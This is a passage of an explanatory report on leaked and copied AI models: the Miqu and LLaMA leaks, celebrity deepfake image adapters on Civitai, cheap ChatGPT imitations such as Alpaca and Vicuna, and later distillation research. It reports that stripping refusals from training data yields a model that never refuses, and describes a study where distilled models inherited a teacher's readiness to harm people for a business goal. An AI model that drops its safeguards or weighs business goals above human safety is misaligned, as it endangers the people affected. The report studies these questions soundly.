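A user soon converted Miqu back to the usual 16-bit format. This could not restore the lost precision, but it made the model easier to fine-tune and merge. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* documents an unusual merge of Miqu with itself. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Miqu had 80. The maker stacked layers 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80 into a model with 120 layers and 103 billion weights, without any further training. The description credits Mistral and urges readers to use the company's newer official models.

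Nobody outside Mistral had permission to license Miqu or the versions built from it. The licence file of one fine-tuned version on Hugging Face refers to the leaked upload. Hobbyists could ignore the problem, but a company that built a product on Miqu would have risked a lawsuit. That risk probably protected Mistral's sales to businesses.

Mistral released a new flagship model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024, four weeks after the leak. The company raised more investment in June 2024 and September 2025. In January 2025 Mensch, its CEO, told Bloomberg that Mistral was "not for sale" and was opening an office in Singapore (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he denied plans for an IPO and promoted a renewed focus on open source (Goldman, 2025).

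There is no sign that the Miqu leak slowed any of this. Mistral could be relaxed about it because the model was old and the company already gave others away to win over developers. NovelAI had more to lose, since the stolen files were the product it had just started selling. Its image service still survived, and newer models soon made both leaked models less important.

### Sexual deepfakes and downloadable image models

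The best measurements of misuse concern image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models adapted to depict real people. It searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for the tag "Celebrity" and found 34,439 models, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

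About 80% of these models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which people can share as a separate file. According to guides the researchers found, this takes about 20 pictures of the person, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Hawkins and colleagues then manually checked 15,349 adapted versions of two model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding versions that few people had downloaded.

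| Original model | Versions checked | Versions depicting real people | Civitai downloads of those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

Of the 2,081 versions depicting real people, 96% depicted women, though not all of these were necessarily for making sexual images. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each version's purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Among the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy" and almost 9% were tagged "pornstar". The true share meant for sexual images is probably higher than the tags suggest, because Civitai bans such images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide what a model is for. Download counts don't show how many images people made, and the study could not cover privately shared models.

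None of these figures can be traced to a leaked model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs released their models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, for anyone to download. Some of the Stable Diffusion versions could contain NovelAI's weights through merging, but the researchers did not trace which models each version came from. They also excluded from the hand-checked set any models that produced only cartoon pictures, the kind NovelAI's model was made to produce.

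The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users obtained a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion before its public release in August 2022 and used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The entry relies on a single news report. Stability AI published the same weights later that month, so the leak gave those users access days or weeks early.

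## LLaMA: a research model that leaked within days, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, as it had done with the largest version of OPT the year before. This gave researchers more access than an API like GPT-3's, but was more restrictive than a public download. The weights leaked a week later.

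Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a noncommercial research licence and said that Meta would decide on access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to study the known faults of large language models, including bias, toxic comments and made-up facts. The first complaints were about who received access, and a news article saved by News Sniffer mentions accusations that Meta favoured western applicants.

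### From application form to torrent

A 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. Most accounts date the post to Friday 3 March, though Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the Thursday. Someone then proposed an edit to LLaMA's GitHub page, where Meta had published the code for running the model. The edit added the torrent beside the official application form, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Anyone can propose such an edit, and it is public whether or not the owner accepts it, so for a time visitors could find the leak through Meta's own code page.

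The torrent was slow at first, and Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, faced a wait of more than 16 hours. While waiting, he looked through the files that had already arrived. By his account, posted as shawwn (2023), one of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and the link still worked. He was running the model within about half an hour and told others how to get it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads.

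Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and confirmed that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. In a statement reported in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its release strategy.

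Meta also sent takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero published one and asked Meta and the uploader to discuss it publicly. On 20 March, when people had already been running LLaMA on their laptops for ten days, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, nearly all copies of his. But the repository contained a short script for downloading the weights, which were hosted elsewhere, and the torrent didn't depend on GitHub.

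### Why a small model was worth having

The four LLaMA models had roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, making the largest little more than a third the size of GPT-3. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, explain why they kept the models small. A developer with a fixed training budget can use it for a bigger model or for more text, and earlier research had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. That recommendation gives the best model for the training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to answer requests afterwards. Touvron and colleagues trained their smallest model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving.

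The same choice made the leaked models more useful, because they were cheap to run.

On seven tests of common-sense reasoning with published GPT-3 scores, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on five. The 65-billion-parameter model roughly matched the best models from Google and DeepMind on many tests but fell short on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where it scored 63.4% against 69.3% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Earlier open models were far behind LLaMA. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, had scored 33.6% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%.

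Training the final versions took about 1.8 million hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 chips. At Presser's estimate of about $2 an hour to rent one chip, that would cost about $3.5 million, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries. In the notes to his download script, shawwn recorded that downloading all four models took 98 minutes.

Touvron and colleagues had used only publicly available data and listed their sources, which helped anyone who wanted to rebuild the model legally. One source was Books3, a collection of books that Presser had compiled.

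### Fitting the model on a laptop

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which is two bytes. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights, so it needs

6.7 billion × 2 bytes = 13.4 GB

That is more than most graphics cards had in 2023. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs

6.7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.35 GB

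which fits easily on an ordinary laptop. The same sum for all four sizes gives:

| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 13.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 32.5 billion | 65.0 GB | 32.5 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 65.2 GB | 32.6 GB |

The sizes in the 16-bit column add up to 235 GB, the size of the download Presser recorded. At the size in the 8-bit column, the largest model fits in the 80 GB of memory on an A100 chip. This is consistent with a report Presser quotes from a user who ran that model on one rented A100 for $1.50 an hour.

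Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program has to round. It divides the weights into small groups and stores one scaling number for each. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the program works in steps of 0.1. It stores a weight of 0.33 as the whole number 3 and later reads it back as 0.3. The model still works with many small errors like this because they tend to cancel out. Storing one 32-bit scaling number for every 32 weights adds one bit per weight, which brings the smallest model to about 4.2 GB.

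By 9 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023), a hobbyist guide, had instructions for running 4-bit LLaMA on graphics cards with 6 GB of memory. The next day Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which needed no separate graphics card. His stated aim was to run the model on a MacBook. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the smallest model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter model the following morning. Their 4-bit files took up 4 GB and just under 8 GB respectively. Willison had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine.

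On 12 March another programmer got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer. The weights didn't quite fit in its 4 GB of memory, so it had to keep reloading parts of the model. It took about ten seconds per token, or more than 20 minutes for a 100-word paragraph. A day later, a phone produced one token every 26 seconds. Both were too slow to be useful, but they showed how little hardware the model needed.

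Many early users thought LLaMA was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After changing them, he thought the output was close to GPT-3's. LLaMA was also built only to continue text, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to write something like "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish. It would need fine-tuning to answer questions the way ChatGPT did.

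### Training an add-on instead of the model

Fine-tuning normally needs far more memory than running a model. For every weight, the training program also keeps the latest correction and, in the usual method, two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes for each of these four numbers, fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA takes

6.7 billion × 16 bytes = 107 GB

Low-rank fine-tuning, the method behind most of the celebrity image models on Civitai, avoids nearly all of this. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. The method freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

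W′ = W + BA

In the smallest LLaMA, many of the matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights each. Call one of these matrices W. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. Their product is the same size as W and can be added to it as a correction. This correction can combine only eight independent patterns, a limit called its rank. That is often enough to teach a model a format or a tone, since the knowledge is already in W.

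Correcting two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers this way requires training about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the total. Training them takes negligible extra memory, and the frozen weights can stay in reduced precision.

Eric Wang published code for doing this to LLaMA in mid-March, ten days after the leak. The process took a few hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, according to a timeline in a leaked Google memo that Manson reproduces in *LLaMA Timeline*. Another method, from the end of March, trained only 1.2 million parameters and took an hour. The memo describes a rush of projects that each cost a few hundred dollars or less, including the chatbot Vicuna.

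Such add-ons take up only a few megabytes, and the memo's author concluded that Meta's licence did not apply to them, though this was a legal guess. In practice, add-ons were hard to remove with notices about unauthorised copies because they contained none of Meta's weights. Anyone who wanted to use one could get the original model from the torrent.

### Predictions and documented misuse

After the leak, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody fully knew what such models could do, each one in wide circulation gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes his newsletter on this point. Willison listed romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation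 among the likely harms, and said the last worried him a lot.

Others expected less misuse. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet there seemed to be no documented cases, excluding student cheating and websites filled with AI-written junk. Presser thought that using a language model for harm took talent and patience, which most wrongdoers lack. Biderman of EleutherAI told The Verge that hardware would be the main obstacle, since most people couldn't run the largest version. Gerganov released llama.cpp two days after that article appeared. Most people still couldn't run the largest version, but the smaller ones were good enough for many purposes.

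*'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023), published that June by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, gives the most detailed account of misuse. Siegel found 4chan users swapping guides to running and modifying LLaMA. They posted screenshots of a modified version producing antisemitic conspiracy theories, and of chatbots that played racist or political caricatures. One, "Antifa Patty", was a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called most prompts racist or capitalist. Other chatbots, called "smutbots", wrote sexual and extremely violent stories. Siegel estimates that users had made substantial changes to the model within two weeks of the leak.

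Some of these chatbots used the leaked LLaMA weights, but others used Character.AI, an online service open to anyone who signed up, so hobbyists didn't need the leak to make them. Siegel also writes that users got around LLaMA's built-in safety features. This is doubtful, because Meta had released a raw model and did not describe any training to make it refuse requests. The main safeguard was the application form. Siegel worries that such bots could draw people further into extremism. This is plausible, but screenshots of a bot's output can't show whether it changed anyone's mind, and most of the people posting them were already on the far right.

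Other cases were milder or less connected to the leak. A 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, put the 13-billion-parameter model on Discord as a chatbot, BasedGPT, and people got it to produce hate speech. But *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, reports that Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. Some people used the leaked model to write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations with matches.

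In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions. Both the original LLaMA and its successor, Llama 2, came in that size, but the work did not require a leak because anyone could by then download Llama 2 from Meta. Llama 2's terms forbade military use, and Meta said the work was unauthorised, but the company had no way to stop it.

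The wave of phishing that Ladish predicted did not show up in the record, at least not in a form that anyone could trace to LLaMA. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nothing in a scam email identifies the model that wrote it. The visible misuse was mostly offensive text from people who enjoyed showing it off.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", because law-abiding people still had to apply for the model while anyone with bad intentions could take it. His criticism has held up better than most of the forecasts.

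### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the US Senate subcommittee examining AI, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. As an example of how LLaMA differed from a closed model, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a message pretending to be someone's son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote one.

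In their letter, the senators acknowledged arguments for open models, accepting that outside scrutiny can improve safety and that closed systems can entrench large companies. They asked nine mostly practical questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or on its own computers. They requested answers by 15 June.

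Some of their evidence was weak. They cited Stanford's removal of Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, but Stanford had taken it down partly because it gave wrong answers, which is a different problem from misuse. Their complaint about risk assessment was stronger. Touvron and colleagues had tested LLaMA for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and reported that the largest model was the most toxic when asked to be polite. But these tests measure a model's effects on ordinary users and don't address how a scammer might use it.

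Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Open-source developers attacked the letter. Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a company building open models and had earlier worked on spam filters, said spammers wouldn't bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. This is a good answer about bulk spam but a less convincing one about messages tailored to one victim, where the writing used to take the most work.

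### Did the leak cause Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak. This time anyone could get the weights, and businesses could use them. The leak may have forced Meta to allow this, or at least shown the company how much outsiders would do with its model for free, but the timing alone doesn't prove either.

The evidence that the leak influenced Meta's later releases is mostly the timing. Meta had been releasing models to researchers for years, and Touvron and colleagues had announced in February that they planned to release larger ones. Days after the leak, Meta said it would continue open research (Fortune, 2023). These plans didn't depend on a leak, but they also don't explain why Meta moved from allowing only research use to allowing commercial use.

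A Fortune (2024) account of Meta's decision to release Llama 2 suggests that the leak may have been an argument against release. Meta's leaders were deadlocked, and two earlier open releases that had gone badly and drawn criticism from scientists and senators made agreement harder. The mention of senators suggests that LLaMA was one of them. Zuckerberg consulted people on all sides and then decided himself. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

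Zuckerberg had also said in June, in an interview that The Decoder summarised, that people widely respected LLaMA's ban on commercial use. If he was right, the leak had made the model available to hobbyists but not to businesses, and Meta could still choose whether to allow commercial use. The leak probably made that choice easier by showing that there was demand and that a week of restricted access had achieved very little, but it is too strong to say that the leak caused Meta's decision.

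How much the leak mattered to anyone else depends on how soon an equally good open model would have arrived without it. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thought it made little difference. By June, a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. The American chip company Cerebras had trained a set of open models from scratch by the end of March, and Prakash's company was rebuilding LLaMA's training data from the description in the paper. Even Alpaca did not depend on the leak, since Meta had given Stanford the weights.

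Manning also said that LLaMA was not dramatically bigger than the open models before it. This is true of its size but understates its quality, given the gap between 33.6% and 63.4% on MMLU. Going by these dates, the leak gave the public a model of that quality about three months early. Hobbyists used those months to write software such as llama.cpp, which also worked for later models, so the leak may have affected tools for longer than it affected access.

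### Meta's terms after the leak

Meta released Llama 2 openly but with conditions. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed a separate licence from Meta, according to Fortune (2023), a rule that affected only a few of its largest rivals. Nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other language models, which banned distilling it into competing models. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended such limits to The Verge (2023) as a balance between sharing information and protecting Meta's business. Meta had been unable to enforce its earlier restriction on who could get the weights, and had replaced it with restrictions it could sue over, on what large companies could do with them.

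Meta kept to this approach through Llama 4, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which future models it made open. In May 2026 Meta was still distributing Llama under a custom licence that restricts some uses, while calling it open source. That month, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, Meta sent a legal notice to a small project that lets people run language models on their own computers. Meta's full claims were not public, but the site thought they probably concerned Llama's weights.

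## Alpaca and Vicuna: how good the cheap imitations were

LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Developers usually added this ability by paying people to write thousands of example answers. In March 2023, a group at Stanford instead generated the answers with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. Other groups soon made their own cheap imitations of ChatGPT, and for a few months many people in the industry believed that these were nearly as good as the original.

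### Alpaca: 52,000 examples at a cent each

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, adapted a method called self-instruct, in which a language model writes most of the training examples:

1. They started with 175 tasks, each with an answer, that people had written for the original self-instruct project.
2. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same family as the first ChatGPT, and had it write new tasks and answer them. They ended up with 52,000 different examples for under $500, or about a cent each.
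3. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the examples. This took three hours on eight A100 chips, which cost less than $100 to rent.

Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which. The tasks were everyday ones, such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the students, who warned that the test was limited. The tasks were also rather easy, and if both models can write an acceptable email, a judge has little reason to prefer one over the other. Alpaca did worse on facts. It gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

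Stanford's online demonstration of Alpaca used OpenAI's filter for harmful content and a statistical watermark that made the model's text easier to detect. The team acknowledged that people could get around both by training their own version. It closed the demonstration on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The code stayed public, so anyone could still build a version that Stanford couldn't filter.

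OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) gave customers ownership of the answers they received and allowed commercial use, but barred them from using the answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Stanford cited this rule, Meta's noncommercial licence and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures when it limited Alpaca to academic research. OpenAI's rule was hard to enforce beyond the original customer. Someone who downloaded Stanford's 52,000 examples didn't need an OpenAI account and might never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

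### Vicuna's 92%

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from five universities, collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't have to buy any answers. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took a day and cost about $300. The conversations contained real users' requests and follow-up questions, whereas Alpaca's training data consisted of single exchanges that a model had invented. The team announced Vicuna on 30 March and released its weights a few days later, but kept the collected conversations private.

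To measure quality, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions and then grade the answers of two chatbots at a time, giving each answer up to 10 points. Vicuna got 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the team announced "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its post. In a note for the asterisk, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The team's own figures show that the percentage meant little. Unmodified LLaMA often failed to follow the instruction at all, yet it got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, so a score of 92% may still be far from equality. The grades also depended on the opponent. Vicuna's answers to the same questions earned 704 points beside Alpaca's but 638 beside ChatGPT's. A count of wins is easier to interpret, and GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions.

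In June, the same researchers examined this kind of grading more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 35% of cases, usually because it favoured whichever answer came first. In mathematics, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes to a problem it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and showed it that solution while it graded, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

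Leaving out ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4's verdicts reflect human preferences, but weaker evidence that it can detect errors, since a fluent wrong answer may also fool people. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared its grades with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

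| Model | GPT-4's grade for conversation (out of 10) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 2.61 | 47.0% |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 4.53 | 48.1% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 6.39 | 52.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4% |

GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Vicuna closed 71% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in GPT-4's grades, but 22% of the gap in exam scores.

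Developers still use AI models as graders, and some of the same faults persist. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident-sounding answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for long answers varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's model may not work for another's.

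### "We have no moat"

In early April 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau circulated a memo arguing that his company was losing to projects like these. An anonymous person shared it on Discord, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with an introduction by Patel and Ahmad (2023). In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from its competitors. Fortune identified Sernau as the author after the memo leaked.

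Sernau's argument was mainly about speed. A hobbyist could train a low-rank add-on in less than a day for about $100, and others could build on it, one adding instruction-following and the next dialogue. He expected a small model improved many times this way to overtake a giant one that a company had to retrain from scratch. People would then have little reason to pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was futile while researchers kept moving between companies. He called control over how people used the models "a fiction", since anyone planning a use that a company prohibited could choose a free model instead. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its small models.

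Sernau's claim that the free models were about as good as the commercial ones was the weak point. He called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect" but still listed its "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard as a milestone. He also cited Koala, a chatbot that researchers at Berkeley had trained for $100, under a heading that claimed real people couldn't tell a small open model from ChatGPT. Users had preferred Koala or had no preference in just over half of the comparisons, but they had chosen ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala.

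Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo. *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, a reply in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the companies' advantage lay in their users. It roughly guessed that Google and OpenAI each received 100,000 prompts a day, which gave them training material that outsiders could not match. Only about half of the prompts on ShareGPT were useful. It added that most people stay with a familiar product unless a new one is about ten times better, and that businesses would avoid models with doubtful licences. Latent Space's *No Moat* reported that Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, an advocate of open models, said closed models would always be better because their owners could also build on the open ones.

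Interconnects' most damaging point against Sernau's case was that the new open models had mostly learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A group that depends on a rival's outputs can come close to the rival's performance but will struggle to surpass it.

The memo's forecast was partly right. Free models stayed close behind the leading closed models, and by 2026 the best of them trailed by months. But most of that progress came from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which spent heavily on training new base models. Hobbyists' add-ons contributed much less.

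### What the imitations had learned

The Berkeley group behind Koala later published the main critique of models like its own, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The group fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models to imitate ChatGPT. They varied the amount of training text from 300,000 tokens to 150 million. Nearly all of it was free, because people had already posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online. The collection included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

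About 70 paid raters compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. This impressed the researchers at first, but adding more training text soon stopped improving the ratings, whether they came from people or from GPT-4.

The imitations did much worse on tests with definite answers. On MMLU, Natural Questions (which asks for facts that appear on Wikipedia) and a programming test, they scored no better than the plain base model, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

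"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also tested a narrower kind of imitation. Starting from ten sample questions, ChatGPT generated 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and the researchers trained LLaMA only on those.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After training on ChatGPT's general conversations | 10 | 15 |
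| After training on the 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training closed nearly two-thirds of the larger model's gap, while the general conversations widened it.

The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the imitation with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The imitation learned an authoritative tone with even less training. That tone appeared in 57% of plain LLaMA's answers and in 99% of the imitation's after 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation both answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was entirely wrong.

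Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to how models acquire knowledge. A base model learns most of what it knows in its original training, on perhaps a thousand times more text than they used for imitation. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, the student may learn to guess confidently.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that imitators posed little threat to a company with a much better base model. They posed more of a threat to a company that relied on private fine-tuning data and a widely available base model, because a rival with the same base could copy the results cheaply.

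The imitations also became less toxic with more training. The researchers prompted them with text likely to lead to offensive continuations and scored the output automatically. The models had learned to decline as ChatGPT did, so the copiers got part of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without doing that training themselves. But a copier who wanted a model that never refused could first delete the refusals from the training data.

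Zheng and colleagues' experiments support the finding that imitation teaches style, but not the finding that test scores stay flat. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 3,000 selected conversations, and GPT-4 graded it 5.95 out of 10. Training on their full collection of 370 million tokens gave almost the same grade, 6.00. But the model's MMLU score rose from 35.2% before fine-tuning to 37.3% with the small set and 47.1% with the full one. The full collection was more than twice the size of the largest in "False Promise", and the team may have cleaned it better. So a few thousand examples were enough to teach the style, but most of the gain in knowledge came with far more data.

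### Orca's reply

Gudibande and colleagues had acknowledged that imitation might match ChatGPT broadly if someone collected an enormous dataset that was also better and more varied. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers published *Orca*, which argued that both conditions could be met.

Orca's main change was to train on explanations as well as answers. The researchers told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to reason step by step and justify their answers, then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results. A model trained on the reasoning can learn a method that applies to other problems, instead of only the answer to one. The dataset contained about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, roughly a hundred times as many examples as Alpaca's.

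On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about level with ChatGPT, though well below GPT-4. The tasks have definite answers, so tone could not account for the result. The explanations alone may not account for it either, because Orca also had far more data. Much of that data was academic exercises, which resembled the tests more closely than ShareGPT's chats did, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works well on tasks the data covers.

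### What later work changed

By 2025, developers were distilling reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and it was no longer plausible that imitation taught only style. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguished accuracy (how often a model is right on one attempt) from capability (whether it can solve a problem at all, given many attempts). A student model that learned reasoning patterns without new knowledge raised its accuracy from 60% to 68% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but the original model caught up with it when given enough attempts. A student distilled from DeepSeek's model improved on both measures. The paper concluded that distillation extends a model's capability only when it supplies new knowledge.

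That result is close to the 2023 explanation, except that learning a better way to use existing knowledge turned out to be very useful. In 2023 the copied style consisted of lists and a confident tone. A reasoning model's style includes trying a second approach and checking its own work, and *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found more of both in a distilled model than in the model it started from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which student models learned more from answers with a consistent structure than from a stronger model's original, more complex reasoning. "Style, not content" is therefore not a general rule about imitation, though it was a fair description of Vicuna.

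The advice to build a better base model has lasted longer. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copied answers now mostly give a model a start on a new kind of problem, and that the larger gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the essay is right, a copier still needs a capable model and the means to train it further. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested this combination or cleverer ways of choosing questions.

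The contrast between broad and narrow imitation also still mostly holds. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained small models on larger models' answers to science and mathematics questions. The small models' scores generally rose on the exam that supplied many of the questions, even in subjects left out of the training, such as law and history. Their scores mostly changed little on a harder science test and a test of following precise instructions.

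Tang and Yen's main experiment complicates the finding on toxicity. They made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to achieve a work objective. They trained students only on the teachers' correct answers to ordinary questions, excluding harmful requests and refusals. In scenarios that set a business goal against human safety, one student model avoided harm 59% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 31% after training on the other's. Yet standard tests of refusing harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students. ChatGPT's imitators learned to refuse because they were trained on its refusals, whereas Tang and Yen's students picked up part of their teacher's attitude to risk from answers that never mentioned it.

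## AlphaFold 3: a closed scientific model rebuilt in the open

On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, announced AlphaFold 3, a model for molecular biology. They kept the code and weights private, but other developers had their own versions within about four months. The scientists who rebuilt the model worked mainly from its published description, as the students who replicated GPT-2 had done, whereas Alpaca and Vicuna learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. So far, the copies of AlphaFold 3 seem to have done more good than harm.

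### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

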